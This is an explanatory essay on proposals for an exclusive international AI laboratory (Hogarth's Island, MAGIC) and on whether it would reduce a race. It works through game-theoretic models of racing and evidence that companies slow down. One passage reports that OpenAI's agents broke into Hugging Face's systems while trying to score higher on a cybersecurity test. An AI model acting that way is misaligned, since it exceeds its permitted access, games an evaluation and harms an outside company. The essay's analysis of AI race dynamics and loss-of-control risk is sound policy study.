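# An international joint laboratory as the only permitted site for high-risk AI development, and whether it would reduce the race

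## What an exclusive international AI laboratory would be

An exclusive international AI laboratory is a proposed institution in which several states would jointly build the riskiest AI systems and share the benefits, while the law would forbid anyone to build such systems elsewhere (the outside ban). No such laboratory exists. Its supporters mainly want to end what they call a race, in which each developer feels pressure to go faster, or to spend less on safety, because a rival might succeed first.

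Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A developer produces such a system in a training run. For weeks or months, thousands of specialised chips process huge amounts of text and other data, and a program adjusts billions of numbers inside the system until it does well at its tasks. Those numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the system without paying to train it. Compute means the chips and processing time used to train and run a system. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, and one FLOP is one arithmetic operation.

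Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is harder to define. Roughly, it is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. OpenAI's charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Other definitions also require the system to produce new scientific knowledge, and some people use the term for superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Legislators who wanted to ban AGI would have to define it before anyone had built it. Partly for that reason, detailed proposals tend to regulate compute, which inspectors can measure.

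At the end of 2026, private companies build frontier AI, with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind in the lead. Most of their nearest competitors are American or Chinese. A joint laboratory would have to take over work that companies now do for profit, much of it in the United States and China, whose governments regard each other as rivals.

### From Hogarth's island to MAGIC

A joint AI laboratory was proposed before anyone suggested combining it with a ban on high-risk development elsewhere. According to the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, Gary Marcus, an American cognitive scientist, first publicly suggested a "CERN for AI" at a summit in Geneva in 2017. The proposal was modeled on the European particle physics laboratory and would not have required anyone outside the new institution to stop working on AI.

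Ian Hogarth added the prohibition in an essay for the Financial Times in April 2023, *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*. Hogarth had invested in more than 50 AI start-ups and held shares in Anthropic, and he later chaired Britain's AI Safety Institute. He wrote that the compute behind the largest AI models had grown a hundred-million-fold in ten years, while fewer than 100 people at the main laboratories worked on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He suggested that regulators could treat narrowly useful AI like new drugs, which must pass trials. They could treat attempts to build "God-like AI", his name for an autonomous superintelligence, like experiments that make viruses more dangerous, which governments have at times halted.

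Hogarth offered a thought experiment called The Island for the second regime. Experts would try to build God-like AI in a highly secure facility with no outside network connection. Every other attempt would be illegal, and nothing could be sold "off-island" until it was provably safe. Hogarth called alignment an essentially unsolved problem, so a facility that followed this rule might release nothing for a very long time.

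He gave the scheme two short paragraphs and did not say which states would run the facility or who would police the ban. He cited CERN as a precedent for governments taking the profit motive out of research, though no law stops anyone else from building a particle collider. He also wanted a plan to turn the existing companies into a CERN-like organisation, which might supply the new body's staff and would leave it with fewer competitors from the start.

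Six months later, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) developed the same idea into a proposed institution in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*. They object that many proposals would have auditors examine an AI system only after a company has built it. They think this is too late, because a system's abilities may grow quickly during training, and they want someone to be able to abort the run. They conclude that one centralised facility must have a monopoly on development. This does not follow from the timing of oversight alone, since a licensing authority could also give inspectors inside companies the power to stop training runs. The case for a single developer also depends on the premise that licensed companies would keep competing with one another and wear the inspectors down.

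MAGIC has four features, and its authors attach limits to each.

MAGIC would have the exclusive right to train models above a set amount of compute. Member states would order cloud providers, which supply computing power to almost all AI companies, to refuse larger runs, and would check one another's enforcement. Later they would track advanced chips and withhold them from states that stayed out. Narrow systems, such as those that read medical scans or detect fraud, would continue as before. The rule's weakness is that compute is only a proxy for capability. As developers learn to build more capable models with less compute, members would have to keep lowering the threshold, and the MAGIC proposal acknowledges that a compute-based rule might one day become unworkable.

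The laboratory's mandate would be to build powerful systems as safely as possible, with speed secondary. Researchers would start with models at about the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system in 2023, and look for designs that people can understand and whose abilities have known bounds. They would move to more capable models only after proving the current ones safe. If they could not, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. Hausenloy and colleagues concede that they lack substantial empirical evidence for such designs, and that safer systems would probably lose to unsafe ones in an open market. Companies have since gone several generations past GPT-4, so a laboratory that began there today would start well behind systems already in public use. A moratorium on new training runs would not by itself remove those systems.

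To keep the laboratory secure, its sensitive machines would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would work in separate compartments, accept background checks and monitoring of their private lives, and face prison for disclosing secrets. Non-compete clauses would keep them out of similar projects after they left. The paper suggests Singapore, which has good relations with both Washington and Beijing, as a possible site. As evidence that secrecy on this scale can work, it cites the Manhattan Project, which the American military kept secret from 1942 to 1946 and which had about 130,000 people at its peak. This is a poor example because, although the public did not find out, the Soviet Union had sources inside the project, including the physicist Klaus Fuchs, and an AI laboratory would have most reason to fear theft by foreign intelligence services.

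The authors also expect that one closed centre would probably make slower progress on safety than many independent groups. "One laboratory" can mean one authority with several sites, and they would consider a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction, though this would mean some loss of security and control.

**Collective.** States would set up MAGIC by treaty. The United States and China might champion it with a first group of supporters, who would commit early to letting every other country join. The first benefits would be scientific. Narrow systems like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, might yield new medicines, and sharing such knowledge with one more country costs almost nothing. Much later, general-purpose systems might automate a large share of paid work, and members would have to divide the gains. Broad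 membership makes security harder, since every additional nationality among the staff is another possible route for a leak. The proposal therefore combines broad membership of the moratorium with narrow access to the most advanced research. Most members would then give up a technology and trust a few others to handle it for them. Hausenloy and colleagues think the economic benefits and added safety would be enough incentive, but they do not design a mechanism for distributing those benefits.

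The MAGIC proposal explicitly sets aside the larger questions of whether a moratorium is politically feasible and what laws and rules would enforce it. It only sketches a path to one, in which the United States and a few other countries that host most of the advanced AI development impose national moratoria, which then grow into a treaty. It presents MAGIC as one of several possible scenarios.

### Other things called "CERN for AI"

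Most people who ask for a "CERN for AI" want something other than an exclusive laboratory. *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, distinguishes between a pause combined with a merger of the AI companies, a new laboratory that tries to catch up with them, and a centre for safety research. In a reply written with the AI model Claude, the post's author reports that the Simon Institute, a think tank in Geneva, has catalogued 14 prominent proposals and 3 existing projects that use the label. By this account, they include a public counterweight to commercial laboratories, an institute that tests models, a way to secure European computing power, and a joint project that builds frontier models. The reply adds that almost nobody argues explicitly for the pause and merger. That gives too little weight to Hogarth and the MAGIC paper, though it fits what governments have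 taken up so far.

In Europe, "CERN for AI" usually refers to a project for catching up. CLAIRE, a network of European AI laboratories since renamed CAIRNE, has used the phrase since 2018 to campaign for publicly owned AI infrastructure and research. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, adopted it in February 2025, and the Commission then described its planned supercomputing centres, the "gigafactories", as akin to a CERN for AI. Two members of CAIRNE's board, Hoos and Irgens, objected in *The European Commission is playing with words* that CERN rests on a treaty, has its own government-appointed council and concentrates its people and machines in one place, and that they found none of these features in the Commission's plans. Their own aim is still technological sovereignty, meaning a Europe that no longer depends on American companies. The Centre for Future Generations,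 in *EU needs a CERN moment*, estimates that a world-class European developer would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over three years.

*Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) proposes a similar plan for countries beyond the EU, in which "bridge powers", capable states other than the United States and China, would build frontier AI together. It cites a large pool of talent, with 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers coming from or working in countries other than those two.

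A safety research centre would have a different purpose. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho et al., 2023) describes an "AI Safety Project" that would bring leading researchers together and give them computing resources and access to advanced models. By October 2023, Marcus was also calling for a CERN for AI safety. Chatham House, the London policy institute, argues that such a centre would probably not control the most capable systems and would depend on companies to share information that they prefer to keep private.

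Other projects under the label, including Switzerland's International Computation and AI Network and, in practice, the European Commission's gigafactories, mainly supply computing power. They help researchers who could not afford the chips, but do not restrict what anyone trains.

A few other proposals are similar to MAGIC. The Future of Life Institute's *IAEA and CERN for AI* (2024) describes a joint project that would centralise frontier training runs in one facility, and a monitoring agency that could cut off chip imports to states that refuse its rules. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, argues for merging frontier efforts into a single secure and transparent project, and notes that a "CERN for AI" could replace or complement the existing laboratories.

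### Why only the exclusive version would remove rivals

The laboratory can end a race only if it replaces other developers instead of complementing them. If three companies are competing and a group of states founds another developer, there are four competitors, and the new one has public money and national pride behind it. The bridge-power plan allows for further investment "to keep up with the moving frontier", which implies that its developer would be competing too. A safety research centre would not change the number of competitors. Its findings might make all of them safer, but each would still have the same reason to hurry. Shared computing power lowers the cost of entry and may bring in more developers.

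Merging the leading companies would reduce their number, at least for a while. But without a ban on development elsewhere, investors could immediately fund a new company, and engineers who disliked the merger could join it. The ban would therefore do far more than joint ownership to remove rivals. The joint laboratory would let research continue under the ban and give states something in return for accepting it. *Taking control* (Miotti and Wasil, 2023) proposes a version of MAGIC in which the laboratory depends on a global cap on compute to do its research without getting locked into a race.

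An international laboratory need not be exclusive from the start. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, outlines a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies that starts with a pilot project, grows, later absorbs the remaining projects, and only then seeks agreements with adversaries. Until that last stage, the partnership is another competitor, probably a strong one.

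The LessWrong post draws a discouraging conclusion from all this. Its author thinks that the politically realistic version, a catch-up laboratory, would do little for safety, while a pause with a merger would help but will probably not happen. The author would support the merger if a credible offer were on the table, so the quarrel with MAGIC is about feasibility. Even a feasible version would slow the race only if a whole series of conditions held together:

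1. The outside ban covers the work that is actually dangerous. If small training runs can produce dangerous systems, developers can race below the threshold.
2. Every state able to host such work joins, or cannot get the chips to do it alone. One capable state outside is enough to give the laboratory a rival again.
3. Members can detect secret projects, including one another's, early enough to stop them.
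4. The companies' specialists and chips move into the laboratory or turn to permitted work, and the powerful systems that already exist do not become a base for further development outside.
5. Model weights and research methods stay inside. Hausenloy and colleagues warn that techniques for getting more out of small models could, once released, make the largest existing ones far more capable.
6. Member states trust the arrangement for sharing control and benefits, so that none of them prepares a project of its own in case the treaty fails.
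7. The laboratory uses its freedom to go slowly. Without rivals it could afford to wait for proof of safety, but its members might still want the medicines, the money or the military advantage sooner.

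## Why competing developers might neglect safety

Removing a developer's rivals will make it more careful only if competition was leading it to neglect safety. The argument that competition does this starts with the time and staff that safety work requires. Developers have to test models for dangerous abilities, retrain them when the tests find something, and use engineers who could be building the next model to protect the model weights from theft. A developer that skips some of this work finishes sooner, which can be to its advantage if most of the customers, investment or military power goes to whoever finishes first. But an AI system that escapes its makers' control, or helps someone build a biological weapon, endangers everybody, including careful developers. A developer that cuts corners therefore gets the whole advantage of speed and bears only part of the added risk. It also gives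 the others a stronger reason to cut corners, which is why people call this a race to the bottom.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that racing can also make developers secretive and less willing to collaborate on safety research. They worry especially about the least cautious developer, since one failure could cause a catastrophe. A survey they cite found 72 projects aiming at AGI in 37 countries in 2020, and the people behind several of them dismissed safety concerns. Most of those projects could not afford a frontier training run today, so the argument applies mainly to a handful of companies.

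Those companies compete for customers, staff and investors, and the leading ones are all subject to American law. The United States and China may also be competing for military and economic dominance, and no government has authority over both. The same mathematics can describe both races, but evidence that companies are racing is not evidence that states are. A law that ended the race between companies might leave the race between states unchanged.

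### When each side would hold back

In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) built a simple model of two countries for RAND, an American research organisation. Each country chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that gets AGI first receives a payoff A. The other receives a smaller payoff B, which reflects its ability to adopt the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country still gets AGI first with probability x, which is less than a half. If either country accelerates, both countries' payoffs fall by c, which represents the added danger of catastrophe.

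Suppose, with invented numbers, that A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. When both countries keep the baseline pace, each can expect 60. A country that accelerates alone has an 80% chance of the larger prize, so it can expect 84 minus the cost. The payoffs then depend on how large the cost is:

| | If c is 10 | If c is 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the baseline pace | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 74 for the faster country, 26 for the slower | 44 for the faster country, −4 for the slower |
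| Both accelerate | 50 each | 20 each |

Accelerating raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B), which is 24 here. If the other country is already accelerating, both will incur c anyway, so accelerating is always the best reply. If the other country is holding back, accelerating gains the country 24 but also makes it incur c.

When c is 10, accelerating is therefore the better choice whatever the other side does. Both countries accelerate and end up with 50, although both could have had 60. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back would do little to change the outcome, because each side would gain by breaking it even if it trusted the other completely.

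When c is 40, a country that is sure the other will hold back prefers to do the same, since 60 is better than 44. Game theorists call this a coordination game. Mutual restraint and mutual acceleration are both stable, so two countries that both dislike the race can still be stuck in it. In this model, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will do so is greater than 24 divided by c, which is 60% when c is 40 and 80% when c is 30. Verification can help here by raising each side's confidence above that level, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it has to come with some penalty for cheating.

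Much of the disagreement over whether AI is a prisoner's dilemma is about the sizes of B and c. Rendall and colleagues quote Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and fear that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if they thought the alternative was falling behind. In the model, such officials give B a very low value. If B is −100, accelerating is worth 60, and even a cost of 40 no longer deters anyone. Katzke and Futerman (2024) start from similar premises, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states want above all to survive, but argue that a race would make war between great powers and loss of control so much more likely that states face a "trust dilemma", in which each would cooperate if it could rely on the other. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing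 to AGI*, present the prisoner's dilemma as the view of people who favour racing, and reply that these people overestimate the gains and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race as well.

I don't think the mathematics can settle this, because nobody has a good estimate of c. The RAND model also assumes that both countries have the same estimate. If one government thinks the danger is small and accelerates, the more worried government's best response is to accelerate too.

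Abraham and colleagues also model the game over many rounds. In each round, either AGI arrives and the game ends, or both countries collect a smaller return on their work. A country can punish cheating by accelerating in every later round. That threat can keep both countries at the baseline pace if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and the smaller returns are better under mutual restraint. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because fewer rounds remain for punishment, and it only works against cheating that the other country can detect.

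By sharing its results, a joint laboratory would narrow the gap between the payoff from developing advanced AI first and the payoff when another developer does. The ban on high-risk development elsewhere is meant to remove the option of accelerating. But a member that suspects another of running a secret project faces the same incentives to race as it would without the laboratory.

### Why a close race is more dangerous

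In RAND's model, countries can choose only between two speeds. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016), a paper from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents an older model in which each developer chooses exactly how much safety to give up, based on what it knows about its rivals.

Several teams try to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI works as intended, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

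µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. Dropping every precaution adds at most 1 to a team's score. If µ is 10, that is rarely enough to overtake a better team, but if µ is 0.5, it is always enough to overtake a rival that takes every precaution.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. When e is 0, a team does not mind who builds the AI, and when e is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Under each of three assumptions about what the teams know, Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team could gain by changing its own choice alone.

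Take two teams, with e at 1 and µ at 2.

Suppose first that neither team knows any capabilities, even its own. Both choose the same safety level, s, and each wins half the time. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.01/µ, which is 0.005 when µ is 2. Winning is worth s more to it than losing, so it gains 0.005 × s. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, it runs an extra 1% risk of disaster, so it loses 0.005. Because s is at most 1, the gain never exceeds the loss, so both teams take every precaution and the risk of disaster is zero. If µ were 1, the same cut would raise the chance of winning by twice as much, and both teams would lower their safety level to 0.5.

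Suppose next that each team knows only its own capability. With these numbers, each team in equilibrium chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. A team that drew 2 takes every precaution, while a team that drew 0.5 chooses only 0.25, because it would probably lose otherwise. The stronger team still wins. The danger comes from races in which both teams are weak, and the average risk of disaster is 33%.

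Finally, suppose every developer knows everyone's capability. Say the leader has a capability of 1.5 and its rival has 1.2. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.8, the rival could win with a level just under 0.5. That would give the rival almost an even chance of success, which it prefers to getting nothing if the leader wins. So the leader has to cut its safety level to 0.3, the gap between their capabilities, so that the rival could win only by abandoning all precautions. The leader then wins with a 70% chance of disaster. Averaged over all possible draws of capability, the risk of disaster is 42%.

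The formulas in the paper give the following risks of disaster for other cases:

| Teams, enmity and µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 1, µ = 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
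| 5 teams, e = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Knowledge raises the danger because it lets teams cut safety in the races where doing so could change the winner. A team that knows nothing would make most of its cuts in races it was going to win or lose anyway. Whether private or full knowledge is more dangerous depends on the other numbers. In the fourth row, where enmity and µ are both low, full knowledge is safer because the team in second place would rather let its rival succeed than gamble by cutting safety.

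Lower enmity between teams reduces the risk in every case. Having fewer teams usually does too, and Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging groups to merge. But more teams can be safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (µ) at 5, the risk is about 1.3% with five teams and about 3% with two. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and five teams are less likely than two to all be weak.

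A merger of the leading developers would reduce the number of teams and might also reduce the enmity between them. The effect of inspection is less clear. In RAND's game, knowing what a rival is doing helps each side hold back, while in this one, knowing how capable a rival is pushes the leader to cut safety. An inspector who checks training runs for an international agreement would probably learn both things. This may not matter while the agreement holds, because no member is free to respond by cutting corners. But if the agreement begins to fail, every member will know more about how close the race is, which could push the leader to cut safety.

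In the model, teams cannot invest to become more capable, and they choose only once, with no chance to react. It also assumes that a team taking every precaution runs no risk, which no AI developer can promise. I would therefore trust the directions of these effects much more than the percentages.

### Evidence that rivalry changes conduct

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested the basic idea on people. Pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Unsafe development brought faster progress and more immediate reward, but it added to the player's own risk, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The experimenters found that early habits, the opponent's behaviour, fear of falling behind and players' attitudes to risk all contributed to unsafe choices.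 Only the player who took the risk was exposed to it, as in *To regulate or not* (2019), an earlier mathematical model of an AI race. A real AI developer would pass much of the danger on to other people, which should make the temptation to neglect safety stronger. But the participants had no customers, regulators or safety staff to answer to.

There is less direct evidence from companies, since outsiders rarely see how a company decides that it has tested enough. Some safety policies mention rivals, however. In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, allowing it to adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and check that it was not meaningfully adding to the overall danger. Anthropic's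 2024 policy contained a similar provision. Both follow the logic of the RAND game, in which a country that sees its rival accelerate does the same despite the downsides. The provisions show that the companies expected to face this choice, but they are not evidence that either company has acted on them.

The Financial Times reported in the same month that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups days to test new models for dangerous abilities, down from months. People familiar with the process told the newspaper that testing had become less thorough. OpenAI attributed the shorter times to automated tests and more efficient procedures. Competition is a plausible cause, but better tools could account for part of the change.

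Developers now say that they are under this pressure. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, says that every company and country faces intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. It asks the American government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that a commercial race to the bottom can make the risks of AI more acute. Anthropic had already said in June that a pause would hold only if the leading laboratories took part and could show that they had slowed. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa doubted that this was a genuine call to slow down. His suspicion is fair up to a point, because a worried company would say that it would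 stop if the others did, but an ambitious one could also find this convenient to say.

Companies do sometimes slow down on their own. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had paused its model training in the summer of 2026 after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026). Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that such pauses were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

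Anthropic then slowed down without an accident prompting it to. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the main aims were to secure the model weights and improve the model's alignment, and that Anthropic was prepared to wait longer. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In a comment on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post that reproduces the announcement, one reader asked whether Anthropic had merely finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway.

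Using its model, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the forecasters think this is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is so small because Anthropic's other research continues while the training run waits. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Lifland expects this to have a larger effect. If Anthropic kept it up throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, it would delay full automation of that research by about 2 weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about 4 weeks.

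The estimate counts only lost time. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to make its weights much harder to steal, the world may be safer even if dangerous capabilities arrive on nearly the same date. Still, the episode fits the race-to-the-bottom argument fairly well. Anthropic's chief executive wants the whole industry to slow down, but when the company gave up what he regards as a large part of its lead, it delayed dangerous capabilities by only a few days.

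### Rewards for being careful

Competition can also encourage safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei describes a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's responsible practices. He asks people who join Anthropic because of such a practice to tell the companies they turned down. He writes that after a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice, and that customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect. He still calls the race to the bottom "very real", and he admits that a company has the most influence over others when it is in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field.

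Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the November announcement, according to a Reuters report relayed in the newsletter post *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026), so investors did not punish the company for it. One morning's price is weak evidence, especially for a share that had dipped below its initial price the week before.

Liability gives companies another reason to be careful, since a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will spend money to prevent it. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, accepts that markets or the fear of costly regulation may make safe AI profitable, but thinks fierce competition can distort the calculation.

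I think these incentives work well for harms that customers can see and courts can put a dollar value on. A business will drop a supplier whose model leaks its data, but it can't easily tell whether the supplier's next model will resist human control. If that model caused a catastrophe, the damage could far exceed what the supplier could pay. The proposals for a joint laboratory mostly address dangers like this, where the incentives are weakest.

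### Whether states are racing

American officials often speak as though the race with China were a fact. In 2024 a congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" But Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". On this account, some of these actors believe the story, and others may be exaggerating the threat. Much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which have an interest in lighter regulation.

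Rendall and colleagues largely agree. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, doesn't talk or act as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. American policy has also been inconsistent, since Washington has allowed Nvidia to sell its powerful H200 chips to China under conditions. Abraham and colleagues mention evidence that China may care more about spreading AI through its economy than about building the most advanced models.

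This evidence is incomplete, because a government with a secret programme would not announce it. Chinese companies are also competing. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Chinese developers could therefore take the lead if American ones stopped for a year or two, although the narrow gap does not show that Beijing has decided to race for superintelligence.

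Rendall and colleagues warn that belief in a race could also start one, since China may feel compelled to join if the American account of a race becomes widely accepted. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should compete hard, partly because a comfortable lead would give it time to work on safety when it mattered most. The Armstrong model gives this argument some support, since a developer with a larger lead can take more precautions. Rendall and colleagues object that China might attack rather than let the gap grow, and that an American government might not use its lead to work on safety.

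If Ó hÉigeartaigh is right, most of the pressure to cut corners today comes from competition between American companies, and Congress could relieve much of it without a treaty or a joint laboratory. How much this would help depends on how long it takes to make AI safe. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and says little about international agreement in his November essay. Lifland believes a slowdown of many years is necessary, much longer than the American lead over China, so the two countries would probably need a deal even if Beijing is not racing now.

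## What happens to the race when one laboratory replaces several

Two of the reasons that competing companies hurry would not apply to the owners of a joint laboratory. A company that slows down may lose the market to a rival, and one that speeds up bears only part of the danger it adds. The economist Gan (2026) uses a model to quantify both in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

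### A race in which danger builds up month by month

In Gan's model, teams choose how fast to go through a "takeoff period", rather than how much safety to give up, as in the older model by Armstrong and colleagues. This period begins when AI can automate the engineering work behind new AI systems, and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer divides its compute between research into more capable models, safety research and serving customers. Safety research always gets 5%. The developer picks one share for capability research for the whole period, and customers get the rest.

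In a model where compute doubles every six months, a developer that uses half of its compute for capability research gets through the takeoff period in 18 months. Cutting that share to a quarter adds only about four months, for a total of 22.1. The delay is small because a slower developer has many more chips by the later stages, and because research compute has diminishing returns, with four times as much only doubling the pace.

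A catastrophe, by which Gan mainly means people losing control of AI, can happen in any month. Some of the danger comes from using a capable model, and some from training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. Safety knowledge reduces both. A year of safety research at the usual 5% cuts the danger at every later stage to about 36% of what it would have been. Delay therefore means that developers know more when they reach each stage, but also that they spend more months there, exposed to its risks.

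The value of a month, V, is the net benefit of one more month of delay by the whole industry, measured as the relative increase in the chance of getting through safely. If V is 8%, a month's delay raises a 25% chance to 27%. When developers put half their compute into capability research, the extra safety knowledge from a month's delay raises the chance by about 10.8% and the longer exposure lowers it by about 2.6%, so V is 8.3% (calculated before rounding). At slower speeds V is lower, because there is less danger left to remove.

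Each developer owns a business worth B, and one of them will also win a prize, Π, for leading the market. A catastrophe at any developer wipes out everything for all of them. Finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning the prize, and κ (kappa) measures by how much. Gan's value of 0.075 means a one-year head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by 2.5. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three are level. The ordinary cost of waiting for money, r, is 0.25% a month.

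### When a developer accepts one more month

Suppose there are three equal developers, B is 1, and Π is 3. Each developer has a one-third chance of the prize, so each expects a total of 2 if there is no catastrophe. One of them considers finishing a month later.

Waiting alone reduces the developer's expected payoff of 2 by 0.25%. The delay also lowers its chance of winning by κ × 1/3 × 2/3, or about 1.67 percentage points. With a prize of 3, this reduces the expected payoff by another 0.05, or 2.5%, for a total loss of 2.75%.

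In return, the developer makes the world safer, but it runs only one of the three projects, so it removes a third of the danger that all three would remove by waiting a month together. It therefore gains V/3, a third of the full value of a month, and will accept the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75%, which means V must be at least 8.25%.

The same steps work for any number of developers, N. Let π be the prize's share of everything at stake, Π/(Π + NB). The delay costs a developer r + κ(N − 1)π/N and gains it V/N. Multiplying both by N gives the condition for accepting the month:

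V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A common rule, meaning a limit on speed that binds every developer equally, makes them all arrive a month later together. Nobody's chance of the prize changes, and the developers as a group get the full benefit of the reduced danger. Only the cost of waiting remains, so the condition is:

V ≥ r

Gan calls the right-hand side of each condition a hurdle. Developers slow down until V has fallen to their hurdle. The hurdle is 8.3% a month for three racing developers and 0.25% under a common rule, 33 times lower. In the racing condition, Nr appears instead of r because each developer counts only its share of the danger, and κ(N − 1)π appears because speed helps to win the prize.

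With B and Π unchanged, the hurdle is 10.6% a month for four developers, 8.3% for three and 5.0% for two. Setting N to 1 removes the prize term and leaves r, the same 0.25% as under a common rule. Gan's game covers two or more developers, so the figure for one is only an extrapolation from the formula. It is plausible because a sole developer has no one to lose the prize to and bears all the danger of its own speed. On these numbers, the last merger matters far more than the earlier ones. Going from three developers to two lowers the hurdle by 40%, and going from two to one lowers it by 95%.

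### The risk with four developers, three, two or none competing

| | Hurdle per month | Compute spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five racing developers | 10.6% for four | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three racing developers | 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two racing developers | 5.0% | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Common rule | 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

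Four developers already spend everything except the fixed 5% for safety on capability research, so adding a fifth cannot make them go faster. The 0.06% under a common rule still allows some capability research, because compute keeps doubling for 69 months and ends at almost 3,000 times its starting level.

The row for three developers is an assumption, and the other rows follow from it. The 75% is the AI Futures Project's judgement, taken from a worked example. Gan also assumed that racing developers put half their compute into capability research, and worked out how strongly the prize would have to reward speed for this to be their best choice. Nobody has measured κ in a real market.

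Gan also ran the model with a lower danger level, at which three racing developers face a 25% chance of catastrophe. A common rule reduces that to 3.8%. This is a drop of 21 percentage points, compared with 69 at the higher danger level, but it still removes about 85% of the risk. The racing hurdle falls to 1.7% a month.

There is less reason to merge if the danger is much lower. Surveys of AI researchers find median estimates of 5% to 10% for catastrophe, though not specifically for a takeoff at full speed. If the risk at full speed is 5%, a month of delay is worth 0.31% to developers going at the assumed racing pace. That is barely above 0.25%, the point at which even a common rule would stop slowing them. A sole owner with Gan's priorities would then go only slightly slower than the racing developers.

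The length of the takeoff matters less. With κ held at 0.075, if the takeoff would last nine months at the assumed racing pace, racing developers face a 77% chance of catastrophe, which a common rule reduces to 9.8%. If it would last 36 months, the chances are 66% and 3.8%.

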